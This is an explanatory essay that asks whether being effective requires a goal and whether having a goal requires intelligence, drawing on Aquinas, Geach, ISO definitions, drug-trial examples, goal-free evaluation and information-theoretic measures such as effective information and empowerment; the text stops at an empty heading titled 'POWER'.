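# Does Being Effective Require a Goal, and Does Having a Goal Require Intelligence?

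## The two questions and the words they turn on

Effectiveness is the degree to which something brings about a specified outcome. A goal is an outcome that a system, or its behaviour, is directed towards. Philosophers, biologists and engineers apply both words to people, drugs, machines, organs and bacteria, but they disagree about what the words imply. Does something need a goal to be effective? Does having a goal require some form of intelligence? Medieval theologians argued about the goals of animals and arrows, and biologists, psychologists and AI researchers still define goals in incompatible ways.

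People without any training in the subject run into the disagreement. Isaac Lewis (2013), in *thoughts on the relationship between life and intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a system must have goals to be intelligent. One reader asked whether a newborn baby or a sleeping adult would then count as intelligent. Another wondered whether goals have to be consciously chosen, since a simple rule that starts a baby suckling when something touches its lips seems to fulfil a goal. Lewis agreed that goals don't have to be consciously chosen. He replied that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a constant temperature, and that the goal of staying alive explains why a newborn cries when hungry and sucks when it finds a nipple.

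Another commenter objected that AI researchers do not use the word this way. The commenter called the baby a "reflex agent", which responds only to what it currently perceives, whereas a goal-directed agent models the world, predicts its future states and acts to bring about a particular one. Someone else replied that this is AI's own technical sense of the word, which others need not adopt. The two sides agreed on how thermostats and babies behave. In 2014 Lewis added a note saying he no longer held the ideas in the post, but this did not settle what a goal is.

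Lewis claimed that intelligence requires goals, which is easily confused with the converse, that having goals requires intelligence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) likewise treats the ability to accomplish goals as a core component of intelligence. Both claims could be true even if many unintelligent things had goals, just as playing the violin requires hands but most people with hands can't play it.

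### A chain of five claims

The question about effectiveness and the question about goals join up into a single argument:

1. Every cause has effects.
2. Some causes are nevertheless ineffective, so effectiveness needs a standard of success.
3. That standard is a goal.
4. A goal is something intended.
5. Whatever intends has intellect.

If all five claims are true, nothing is effective without an intellect somewhere. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to give up at least one of the claims. Giving one up removes this argument for the conclusion but does not prove the conclusion false.

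Every cause has effects almost by definition, since nothing counts as a cause until it has brought something about. David Hume, in *Why a cause is always necessary*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that "cause" and "effect" are correlative terms, like "husband" and "wife". He warned against drawing too much from this. Every effect must have a cause, but that does not show that everything that begins to exist is an effect, just as the fact that every husband must have a wife does not show that every man is married.

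One example is enough to show that some causes are ineffective. Water thrown on burning oil has dramatic effects, but it is a bad way to put out the fire. Someone who calls the water ineffective is judging it against one possible outcome, the fire going out.

The claim that the standard is a goal is the first substantive step in the argument. *Mistakes in action* (2025), a paper on goal-directedness in living things, holds that activities such as building a nest or learning a song have to be evaluated against a standard of correctness. On that view, wherever there is a goal there is also a standard. But the argument needs the converse, that wherever there is a standard there is also a goal. A standard might instead come from the function of a body part, or from a test that an observer picked because it was easy to run.

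The last two claims carry the argument from goals to minds. They also contain its most slippery vocabulary.

### The words

The table fixes a sense for each of the main terms. Everyday speech runs several of them together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Any change that a cause brings about, wanted or not | Rain soaks the washing on the line |
| Effectiveness | The degree to which something brings about a specified outcome | A raincoat keeps out nearly all the rain |
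| Standard of success | Whatever settles which outcome counts as success and how much of it is enough | The pass mark in an exam |
| Goal | An outcome that a system or its behaviour is directed towards, with or without a mind | For a homing salmon, reaching the stream where it hatched |
| Intention | A mental state of aiming at an outcome that one has in mind | Someone sets off to buy milk |
| Function | What a part or trait is for | The heart's function is to pump blood |
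| Representation | An inner state that stands for something else, consciously or not | A rat's memory of where the water is |
| Intelligence | The ability to fit means to ends flexibly, by learning, inference or modelling; it comes in degrees | A commuter works out another route when the bridge closes |
| Intellect | The power to conceive of an end as an end and to work out means to it | An architect weighs whether a house is worth building, and then how to build it |

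A standard of success may be exact or loose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a person whose goal is to keep an office within 2°C of 20°C, where a thermometer can show whether they have succeeded. The paper also counts an artist's desire to make a "good" piece of art as a goal, although the measure of success is partly subjective and need not be fixed beforehand. A loose standard makes effectiveness harder to assess.

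Goals also differ from effects, because a goal can go unreached. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), a philosopher's review of how biologists talk about goals, mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon's swimming is still directed towards the stream. Being directed towards an outcome is called "goal-directedness", and the salmon has this property even though it is ineffective at getting home.

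Function and goal are harder to distinguish. Okasha points out that a stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Any trait can have a function, but only activities, processes and whole organisms can have goals. Even when a behaviour has both, they may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial lamps indicate that the goal of this movement is to stay at a roughly constant level of light. Wright thought its function was to provide a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says the function is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts Wright's broader point that a behaviour may track one thing and be useful because of another that usually goes with it. Anyone assessing how effective the plankton's movement is must first decide whether to measure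 how well it keeps them at a constant light level or how well it helps them escape predators.

"Intend" has had two senses since at least the thirteenth century. In *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argued that animals without reason intend things in one sense but not the other. In the first sense, a thing intends whatever it tends towards, even if something else moves it. An arrow tends towards the target because an archer shot it, and an animal tends towards food because natural instinct moves it. In the second, which Aquinas considered the proper sense, to intend an end is to order something towards it, and only reason can do this.

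The argument works only if "intend" has the same sense in both of its claims, that every goal is intended and that whatever intends has intellect. In the loose sense, the first claim is easy to grant, but the second is far from obvious, since arrows also intend in this sense. In the strict sense, intending requires reason by definition, but someone has to show that every goal is intended in that way. The table's definition of intention falls between Aquinas's two senses. It requires a mind with an outcome in view, but leaves open whether that mind must also be able to reason about means.

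The strong notion of intellect also comes from Aquinas, who distinguished two ways of knowing an end. An animal with imperfect knowledge merely apprehends the thing, through its senses and a natural power of estimation, and moves towards it at once. Perfect knowledge includes understanding the thing as an end and how the means relate to it. A person with that knowledge can deliberate, and can decide not to pursue the end. By this measure, a rat that learns its way through a maze might have a fair amount of intelligence but no intellect. The questions "Does a goal require intelligence?" and "Does a goal require intellect?" may therefore have different answers, and evidence about clever animals bears much more directly on the first.

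### Three readings of "requires intellect"

Someone who claims that goals require a mind may mean that they require consciousness, a representation of the outcome, or a flexible choice of means. In the familiar human case, all three occur together. According to Okasha, the philosopher Ernest Nagel said that the view tying goals to minds takes as its model an intelligent agent who consciously pursues a goal and has a mental representation of it. In other cases, one requirement can be met without the others.

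On the consciousness reading, a thing has a goal only if it is aware of something, at least of what it is after. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that people do some purposive actions because they are aware of reasons for them, and others without any such awareness. If he is right, acting for a purpose does not always involve awareness of one's reasons. A weaker version of the reading could still be true, because a creature could be conscious of the food in front of it and have no notion of a reason. The LessWrong thread raised the question of consciousness, but neither side made it a requirement for having a goal.

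On the representation reading, a goal requires an inner state that stands for the outcome and helps to bring it about. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report that both cognitive science and computer science conceive of goals this way, as cognitive states that combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. In their example, a person with the goal of running the Boston marathon has a mental state that favours whatever makes the run more likely, such as training, eating well and turning up at the starting line. If she also has the goal of avoiding injury, she will lengthen her practice runs only gradually, and will start stretching if she learns that it helps. Goals differ in this respect from habits, which may persist regardless of such information, and from desires, which may never affect behaviour. Abel and Ho say that these features motivate most formal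 accounts of goals, but do not present them as necessary and sufficient conditions.

A system can represent a goal without being conscious of it. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to organisms and to subsystems within them. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by comparing an inner state that represents the goal with the actual state, then changing the actual state to match. But it is hard to say when a state that steers behaviour also represents something. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, addresses this problem for what she calls directive states, which shape what a system does. An answer would help to decide whether the setting on a thermostat's dial represents a temperature or is just another part of the mechanism.

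On the flexibility reading, having a goal requires the ability to choose among means and to change them when they stop working. Researchers on animal behaviour often test for something like this. For instance, they may move the water in a maze to a new place. Abel and Ho explain that if a rat with little training then stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, whereas continuing to go there would suggest habit. Okasha doubts that anyone can write a fully explicit behavioural test. His own proposal for animal behaviour, which he admits is vague, is that behaviour counts as goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires.

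Behaviour can look flexible without being guided by a representation of the outcome. Okasha cites the hunting spider *Portia*, which takes detours around obstacles even when it must lose sight of its prey, and appears to scan the ground before setting out. Experiments showed no planning. The spider follows a rule of thumb about whether it sees horizontal lines, and the rule happens to lead it along the most direct route. Conversely, a device could store a description of its target and have only one way of reaching it.

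Specialists have a disagreement similar to the one on the forum. An insect that flies towards a light shows goal-directed behaviour in the sense that Okasha finds in mid-twentieth-century debates about biology. Many students of animal cognition treat the same insect as the standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because instinct drives it. Recent theories also differ. Abel and Ho speak of mental states, whereas *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the nature of agency, describes the minimal goal-directedness of living things as a bias in how they are organised, by which they offset disturbances and keep themselves going. It explicitly denies that this is a mental purpose.

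### Whose goal?

The conclusion of the chain is that there must be an intellect "somewhere", a deliberately vague word. It leaves open whether the effective thing must have the goal itself or whether it is enough for someone else to have it.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, follows Aristotle in distinguishing intrinsic ends from imposed ones. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces by its own nature, so those ends are intrinsic to it. A bed exists to be slept on, but its wood has no natural tendency towards that end, which makers impose and users sustain. Fourie argues that AI systems are like the bed because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment, however elaborate their internal activity. *A Matter of Time* similarly distinguishes machines, whose goals an outside observer usually specifies in advance, from living systems,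 which generate their own most basic goal of continuing to exist.

The thermostat shows why the division matters. Lewis said that its ultimate goal is to keep people warm, and a commenter in the thread replied that most thermostats heat a room whether or not anyone is in it. The reply is a reason to doubt that the device has the goal of human comfort, but the householder who installed it can still have that goal. The thermostat can be effective by the householder's standard without having any goal of its own.

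A defender of the chain can make either of two claims. The stronger claim is that anything effective must itself have a goal, and therefore an intellect. Any effective hammer is a counterexample to this. The weaker claim allows the goal and the intellect to be someone else's, as an arrow flies towards its target because of the archer's plan. This claim fits tools, but it is harder to apply to things that nobody made, such as a bacterium swimming towards oxygen. Aquinas held that God directs everything in nature that lacks reason towards its end, as an archer directs an arrow. A defender who doesn't accept this answer must find another intellect behind the bacterium's swimming or deny that the swimming is effective.

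## Why having effects is not the same as being effective

A medicine, like water thrown on burning oil, can have effects without being effective. A pill sold for migraine is ineffective if it dries the mouth and makes some people sleepy but does not relieve migraine.

Even a useless pill has effects once someone swallows it. The stomach dissolves it, the blood carries it round the body, and the liver or kidneys get rid of it. When people say that a migraine pill "has no effect", they mean that it has no effect on migraine, and they leave out "on migraine" because everyone knows what the pill is for.

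A thing can have large effects without being effective. A fatal overdose changes the patient more than any successful treatment would, but nobody calls it an effective treatment for migraine. It is also unclear how to add up effects of different kinds. Whether a dry mouth is a larger effect than an hour's extra sleep depends on what we choose to measure. Numerical measures of causal influence are a more careful way to define the size of an effect, and they are defined without reference to a goal.

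To judge whether the pill is effective, a person needs to know the missing outcome, relief from migraine, and have some idea of how much relief is enough. A pill that shortened a two-day migraine by five minutes would bring some relief, but few doctors would call it effective. Calling something "effective" therefore requires a threshold, though often a vague one. A comparison using "more effective than" needs only an outcome and a way of ranking things by it. Molecule for molecule, methane is more effective than carbon dioxide at trapping heat. A chemist can establish this without deciding how much trapped heat would be enough or wanting any heat to be trapped.

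### Effective at what?

If someone calls a thing effective, it makes sense to ask "at what?" or "against what?", but neither question makes sense if they call a book red. Sometimes the noun makes the answer clear, as with an effective painkiller, which is effective at relieving pain. A listener who hears only "an effective object" learns almost nothing, because "object" doesn't indicate what the thing is effective at.

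In *Good and Evil* (1956), a paper on the logic of moral words, Geach described adjectives whose meaning depends on the noun in this way. He called an adjective "predicative" if a phrase containing it splits into two separate statements, and "attributive" if it does not. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red", so "red" is predicative. "Big" is attributive, because "this is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, then since a flea is an animal, a big flea would be a big animal.

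Geach held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, meaning that a thing can only be good or bad as a particular kind of thing. He imagined looking at a distant object with a friend who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes. He can see that it is red, his friend can see that it is a car, and by pooling what they know they learn that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by having one of them establish that it is good and the other that it is a car.

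"Effective" works the same way. Some antihistamines are sold both as hay-fever remedies and as sleeping pills, and one of them might be an effective hay-fever remedy without being an effective sleeping pill. Geach gave a parallel example for "good". A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act.

Nouns differ in how much of a standard they supply. Geach considered an opponent who claims to understand "good hygrometer" without knowing that hygrometers are for measuring humidity. He replied that such a person does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so knows only how to find out what a good one would be. He thought "thing" and "event" were too empty to carry any standard. He considered it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, although it was certainly a bad thing to happen to a living organism. Asking whether the murder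 was "an effective event" makes no more sense, because it was effective at ending Caesar's life but not at restoring the Roman republic.

Painkillers, teachers and loft insulation have no feature in common that makes them all effective, but that does not make the word "effective" ambiguous. Geach answered the same complaint about "good" with an analogy from arithmetic. No single multiplier squares every number, since squaring 2 means multiplying by 2 and squaring 3 means multiplying by 3. "The square of" is still not ambiguous, and once someone names a number, its square is settled. Likewise, once someone specifies the outcome, the threshold and the circumstances, whether a drug is effective is a matter of fact.

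Critics of Geach have objected that a person can call a nuclear missile bad, even evil, while admitting that it is an excellent missile. "Bad" then seems to describe the missile without reference to what kind of thing it is. This objection may succeed against Geach's thesis about "good" and "bad", but "effective" has no such use. Anyone who calls the missile effective means effective at something, such as destroying cities or deterring an enemy.

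If anything, "effective" requires more context than "good", because the noun it describes often doesn't specify the intended outcome. Someone who knows exactly what a drug is still can't tell from the phrase "an effective drug" whether the drug works against pain, infection or baldness. "Effective" has to be understood relative to an outcome, and a noun is only one way to specify it.

A person can apply the standard without caring about the outcome. Geach pointed out that somebody with no interest in cricket could understand the game well enough to say what makes a good batting wicket, and that calling a man a good burglar isn't normally praise. Likewise, a detective can call a poison highly effective. The detective needs to know what the poisoner wanted, but doesn't have to approve of it.

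### Where "effective" means "operative"

Some uses of the word "effective" seem to involve no standard. The effective date of a law is the date on which it comes into force, so a law against littering can be effective from 1 January but completely ineffective against litter. Mathematicians have a similar usage, in which "effective" means having some effect or other. In group theory, a branch of algebra, a group of transformations acts "effectively" if every transformation in it, except the one that moves nothing, moves at least one point.

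These are genuine exceptions, but the argument can allow them because they use "effective" in a different sense. One sign is that this sense has no degrees. A law can be slightly effective at reducing litter, but it can't be slightly effective from 1 January. The claim that effectiveness needs a standard is about the sense in which one thing can be more effective than another, or can fail to be effective despite all its effects.

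Other technical uses of "effective" also have a standard built in, though they look like exceptions. In logic, an effective procedure is a method that gives the right answer to every problem of a certain kind in a finite number of mechanical steps, as long division does. A procedure that runs for ever on some of the problems is not an effective procedure for that kind of problem, however many steps it carries out.

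Pharmacologists also define an effective dose relative to a specified outcome. The median effective dose, or ED50, is the dose at which half of a population shows a specified response. If a sedative makes half of those who take it drowsy at 10 mg and puts half of them to sleep at 40 mg, its ED50 is 10 mg for drowsiness and 40 mg for sleep. An ED50 therefore has no clear meaning unless the response is named. The response need not be desirable. When it is death, toxicologists call the dose the median lethal dose, or LD50.

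### Working definitions

People who measure effectiveness professionally have written definitions that specify the missing outcome. The most widely used comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, its vocabulary for quality management. ERA's *Effectiveness*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, quotes it as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". According to an accompanying note, this is one of the core definitions for ISO's management standards. ISO replaced the 2015 edition with *Quality management* (2026) in May 2026, but ERA also lists the same definition from a 2024 standard on managing assets.

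The definition requires both carrying out planned activities and achieving planned results, but one can happen without the other. Suppose a charity plans to hold 50 evening classes and teach 500 adults to read. If it holds every class but only 100 people learn to read, it has carried out its planned activities but fallen well short of its planned results. The definition does not specify how to combine the two into a single degree of effectiveness.

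Judging effectiveness against a planned result makes it depend heavily on the target. In an example from DQS, a company that certifies management systems, measures that prevent 95% of errors are effective if the target was 95%, but probably not if it was 98%. DQS allows people to call an activity "80 % effective", but holds that it is only "actually effective" if it achieves the planned result in full. Ordinary speech also uses the word in both ways, as a matter of degree and as a pass mark.

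For products, ISO judges effectiveness by the user's goals rather than the planner's. Its 1998 standard on usability, as quoted by NIST, the US standards institute, defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". A passenger who buys a train ticket for the wrong day has failed on accuracy, and one who gives up before paying has failed on completeness. A later edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability in terms of specified users, goals and context of use, and explicitly not as an attribute of the product. The same ticket machine can work well for a commuter and be unusable for a tourist who doesn't know the station names.

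Medical researchers use "efficacy" for how well a treatment works under the controlled conditions of an explanatory trial, and "effectiveness" for how well it works in ordinary practice. A tablet that patients must take four times a day on an empty stomach might have high efficacy in a trial where nurses supervise every dose, but low effectiveness among people who are at work all day. The intended outcome is the same in both settings, so judging how effective something is can require specifying the conditions as well as the outcome.

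Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, drew a different contrast, between effective and efficient action, in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He called an action effective when it attains a specific desired end. An effective action is inefficient if it also has unsought consequences that are unwelcome and matter more than that end, and efficient if the unsought consequences are trivial. Flooding a house to put out a fire in a waste-paper basket is effective but inefficient. Most people now use "efficiency" to mean getting a result with little time, money or effort. Barnard's distinction allows for an action that achieves exactly what someone wanted but that they still regret.

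Most of these definitions mention a plan, a goal or a desired end. They are weak evidence for the chain's next claim, that the standard is always a goal, because they come mainly from management and product design, where somebody nearly always has a plan. The claim also covers cases where nobody does. Harvey's (2004) *Analytic Quality Glossary* is more permissive, defining effectiveness as the extent to which an activity "fulfils its intended purpose or function". If "intended" applies only to "purpose", the standard could be a function that nobody intended.

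### One trial, several verdicts

Whether a drug counts as effective depends on the standard used to judge it. In an invented trial, researchers give a new drug to 1,000 patients with high blood pressure and a placebo to another 1,000, and follow both groups for five years. Blood pressure falls by 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) more in the drug group, but 40 people in each group have a stroke.

In a real trial, equal counts of 40 would leave a good deal of doubt, because the usual margin of error would run from a reduction in risk of about a third to an increase of about a half. In this example, the drug truly makes no difference to strokes. The table applies four standards to these results.

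| Standard of success | Result in the invented trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood pressure by at least 5 mmHg more than placebo | 10 mmHg | Effective |
| Lowers blood pressure by at least 15 mmHg more than placebo | 10 mmHg | Ineffective |
| Prevents strokes | 40 strokes in each group | Ineffective |
| Lowers blood pressure more than an older drug that manages 12 mmHg | 10 mmHg | Less effective than the older drug |

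The drug had the same effects on the same people in every row. Two doctors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the drug is effective, because one judges it by blood pressure and the other by strokes.

That doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary. Most patients take blood pressure drugs because high pressure usually brings a higher risk of strokes and heart attacks. Hearing that this drug is effective at lowering pressure doesn't help a patient who wants to avoid a stroke. But the drug works well for a physiologist who wants to see how the kidneys respond when pressure drops.

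Sildenafil is a real case in which people changed the standard. Its developer, Pfizer, first tested it as a treatment for angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. The results were disappointing, but some of the men in the early trials reported erections. Pfizer then tested the drug for erectile dysfunction, and the US regulator approved it for that use in 1998 under the name Viagra. Sildenafil relaxed blood vessels by blocking an enzyme whichever condition the researchers were studying, but it was a great success only when judged as a treatment for erectile dysfunction.

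Everyone involved first thought of sildenafil as a heart drug. One view is that it was already effective against erectile dysfunction then, because a thing can be effective at producing an outcome before anybody has that outcome as a goal. The opposing view is that erections were only a side effect until someone wanted a drug to produce them, and that calling the drug "effective" made sense only from then on. Both sides accept that the drug had this effect on the body from the beginning. They disagree about whether effectiveness can be judged against a merely possible goal or only against a goal somebody actually has.

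### Whose standard?

People with different interests in something may judge it by different standards. Suppose a landlord installs a prepayment meter, which cuts off the electricity when the credit runs out. The designer wanted the meter to bill accurately, and it does. The landlord wanted to end unpaid bills, and it does that too. The tenant wants a warm flat but has no heating for part of January. A researcher studying the scheme might count how many tenants fall ill. Each of them can correctly say whether the meter is effective by their own standard, but all four standards come from the people judging the meter rather than from the meter itself.

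The designer's or planner's standard is often the easiest to find, because somebody has written it down. But if effectiveness means achieving planned results, an organisation can become more effective by planning to achieve less. Stated aims may also have little to do with what a system does. The management consultant Stafford Beer responded with the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", and added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

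Beer's slogan is a useful warning against taking official aims at face value, but it would go too far as a definition. If a system's purpose were whatever it does, no system could fail at its purpose, and everything would be perfectly effective. For example, the migraine pill's purpose would be to dry the mouth. It must be possible to fall short of a standard of success. Beer's remark about constant failure is milder than the slogan because it leaves room for a system that fails some of the time.

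In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced "goal-free evaluation", a way of judging social and educational programmes in which evaluators ignore the planners' aims. Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, recounts that Scriven got the idea from product tests by Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Product testers choose criteria, set performance standards, test the product and compare the results with the standards, without asking the manufacturer what the engineers were trying to do. Programme evaluators, by contrast, usually judged a programme against its own objectives, and some of them received Scriven's proposal with disbelief.

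In Scriven's version, the evaluator is kept from learning the programme's stated goals. The evaluator looks for all the programme's effects, including unplanned ones, and compares them with the needs of the people affected. Scriven reasoned that if a programme is achieving its stated goals, the evaluator should notice those achievements anyway, and if the evaluator doesn't, the goals are irrelevant. An evaluator who knows the goals may look only for the effects the planners hoped for and overlook harm elsewhere.

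Sometimes evaluators have to work without knowing a program's goals. In 2005 anonymous donors gave a very large sum to make college free for graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, but refused to state their goals publicly. As Youker points out, any evaluation of the scheme is therefore goal-free by default. He also describes "goal-dismissive" evaluations, in which evaluators don't try to avoid learning the goals but give them no special weight. He thinks this is closer to the practice of product testers, who may know a manufacturer's aims but ignore them.

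The natural objection is that the evaluator's goals have replaced the planners'. Somebody must still decide which effects to examine and which of them count as good. An evaluator who cares about exam results will examine those, and may reach the opposite verdict on the same programme from one who cares whether children enjoy school.

Scriven can reply that what people need is not simply up to the evaluator. A child with an iron deficiency needs iron whether or not the evaluator, the school or the child wants it, and a doctor can establish the deficiency with a blood test. An evaluator who overlooked it would be making a mistake, which would be impossible if needs were only the evaluator's preferences.

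The reply works best for needs of this kind. It is weaker for a claim that teenagers need self-confidence or that a town needs a theatre, where an evaluator's values are more easily mistaken for a finding. Even iron is needed for the sake of something else, health, so the objector can ask why health is the standard. If the answer is that people want to be healthy, the need depends on a goal. A defender of needs would have to say that health is a standard for a living body regardless of what anyone wants, and therefore that some standards are not set by any person.

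Some supporters of goal-free evaluation no longer appeal to needs. The evaluation scholar Evert Vedung dropped both goals and needs from his version, partly to save time. Youker follows Vedung and regards a separate assessment of needs as unnecessary. Yet under the last of Youker's four principles, the evaluator must determine how far the effects are positive, negative or neutral. That rating requires a standard, and without needs it is harder to see where the standard could come from other than the evaluator. In his first goal-free evaluation, which Scriven supervised, Youker did report the needs that the organisation seemed to be trying to address, judging by its actions and their outcomes. Needs identified in that way look a lot like goals that the evaluator has inferred from the organisation's behaviour instead of from its own statements.

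An evaluator could avoid the objection by listing a programme's effects without rating them. But even a long, accurate list would not show whether the programme was effective, just as a full list of what the migraine pill does to the body would not show whether the pill was effective. Effectiveness needs a standard of success, whoever sets it. The effective thing itself doesn't have to intend anything, since a pill can cure migraines without intending to.

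## Measures of causal influence that mention no goal

Researchers who study causation and artificial agents have devised numerical measures of how much influence something has over what happens next. Two of these measures are defined without reference to a goal, and the researchers who devised one of them call it "effectiveness". If these measures capture effectiveness in the ordinary sense, then something can be effective even if nobody and nothing has a goal. The third claim in the chain, that the standard of success is a goal, would then be false.

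### A coefficient called effectiveness

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, asked whether a large-scale description of a system can capture its causal workings better than a description of every small part. A brain, for example, can be described neuron by neuron or region by region. To compare descriptions, they used effective information, which measures how strongly a system's present state shapes its next one.

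To calculate it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its n possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides, on average, about the next state. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Effective information can't exceed log₂ n, so dividing by log₂ n gives a coefficient between 0 and 1:

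effectiveness = effective information ÷ log₂ n = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism is 1 if each state can lead to only one next state, and 0 if each state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all the states lead to a single state, and 0 if the system as a whole ends up in every state equally often. The table applies these definitions to four systems, each with the states A, B, C and D. The last column applies a different standard, reaching A in one step from a randomly chosen start.

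| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information | Effectiveness | Chance of reaching A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: A leads to B, B to C, C to D, D to A | 1 | 0 | 2 bits | 1 | 25% |
| Two-to-one: A and B lead to A, C and D lead to C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 50% |
| All-to-one: every state leads to A | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 100% |
| Random: every state leads anywhere with equal chance | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 25% |

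Among the three deterministic systems, the two standards give opposite rankings. The all-to-one system reaches A every time, but its effectiveness is 0 because its starting state makes no difference to where it ends up. Similarly, a door with a closing spring is shut a minute later whether it starts wide open, half open, ajar or shut. The spring closes the door reliably, yet it gets the same score as a door that swings at random.

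The coefficient measures how successful a causal structure is "in turning interventions into unique effects", as Hoel (2016) puts it in *When the map is better than the territory*. The door spring is bad at giving different causes different effects, so its low score is correct. The 2013 paper, reprinted in Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), describes degeneracy broadly as having several ways to achieve the same effect or function. Such degeneracy is an advantage for many purposes.

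### The choice of states and weights

The same system can get different scores depending on how someone divides it into states. Hoel gives an example with eight states. The first seven lead at random to one another, and the eighth always leads to itself. Described this way, the system has an effectiveness of 0.18 and just over half a bit of effective information. If an analyst treats the first seven states as one, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself. Effectiveness then rises to 1 and effective information to 1 bit.

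Part of the increase comes from the weights. The experimenter starts the system in the eighth state one time in eight under the original description, but one time in two under the simplified one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argues that the weights for a large-scale description should come from the small-scale one. The combined state would then have a weight of seven-eighths. With those weights, the simplified description has exactly as much effective information as the original.

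*Flickering Emergences* defends equal weights as a statistical approximation to an experiment, which keeps the result from depending on which states happen to be common. Hoel adds that inheriting weights from the small scale would be absurd, because anyone assessing how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to account for the number of atoms in each.

Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, partly in response to criticism of equal weights. He still recommends equal weights, but no longer needs them to show that a large-scale description can score higher. The new theory uses sufficiency, which is how likely the effect is given the cause, and necessity, which is how unlikely the effect would be without the cause. Determinism and "specificity" (1 minus degeneracy) generalize these. Determinism plus specificity minus 1 equals the old effectiveness coefficient, as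 Hoel (2026) notes in *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

The revision therefore doesn't raise the door closer's score. With sufficiency and necessity, the two-to-one system's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, but the permutation stays at 1 and the all-to-one system at 0. The revision also makes some scores less dependent on the weights. Suppose the permutation starts in A 97% of the time and in each of the other states 1% of the time. Its old coefficient falls from 1 to about 0.12, but its score for sufficiency and necessity stays at 1.

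Other measures of causal strength are similar to Hoel's. *Consilience in Causation* examined more than a dozen, many from different fields, and found that large-scale descriptions could score higher than small-scale ones on all of them. Researchers therefore commonly measure influence without mentioning a goal, and objections to one formula won't answer the challenge.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent, such as an animal or a robot, could influence what it later senses. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the formula for an agent that takes n actions in a row:

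empowerment = the maximum, over all probabilities p(a₁, …, aₙ), of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and S is what the agent senses immediately after the last one. I is mutual information, the number of bits the actions provide about S. Its value depends on how often the agent would choose each sequence of actions, and empowerment is the highest value that any choice of those frequencies could give. Engineers call a maximum of this kind a channel capacity and use it to describe how much information a telephone line can carry.

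When actions have predictable results, empowerment can be calculated by counting the states an agent can reach. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. For example, a robot might sense which square of a grid it is on and be able to stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. In the middle of a large empty grid, it can be on any of five squares after one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, it can be on only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. With two actions, its empowerment rises to about 3.7 bits in the middle (13 squares) and 2.6 bits in the corner (six squares). A robot with walls on all four sides has zero empowerment however many actions it takes.

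In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call empowerment "task-independent" because it isn't evaluated against any specific goal. They begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say it is better to own even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness, and the same formula can apply to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status or the sugar around a bacterium.

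Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do. A robot that never leaves the middle of the grid has as much empowerment as one that keeps moving. Empowerment also has the door closer's problem. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that it is zero when every action leads to the same next state. If a lift goes to the ground floor whichever button a passenger presses, she has no empowerment over where she ends up, even if the ground floor is where she wants to go.

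The formula uses whichever action weights give the highest value, so nobody has to choose them, but someone does have to decide which actions and sensors to include. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) mentions a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a sensor as selecting the parts of the future state that "the agent seeks to control", which sounds much like a goal.

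The choice of sensor can even change which of two robots has more empowerment. Suppose one robot is in a north–south corridor, where it can move either way or stay put, and another is at the west end of an east–west corridor, where it can only stay or move east. If both sense their exact square, the first has about 1.6 bits of empowerment and the second has 1 bit. If both sense only how far east they are, the first has none and the second still has 1 bit.

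### POWER

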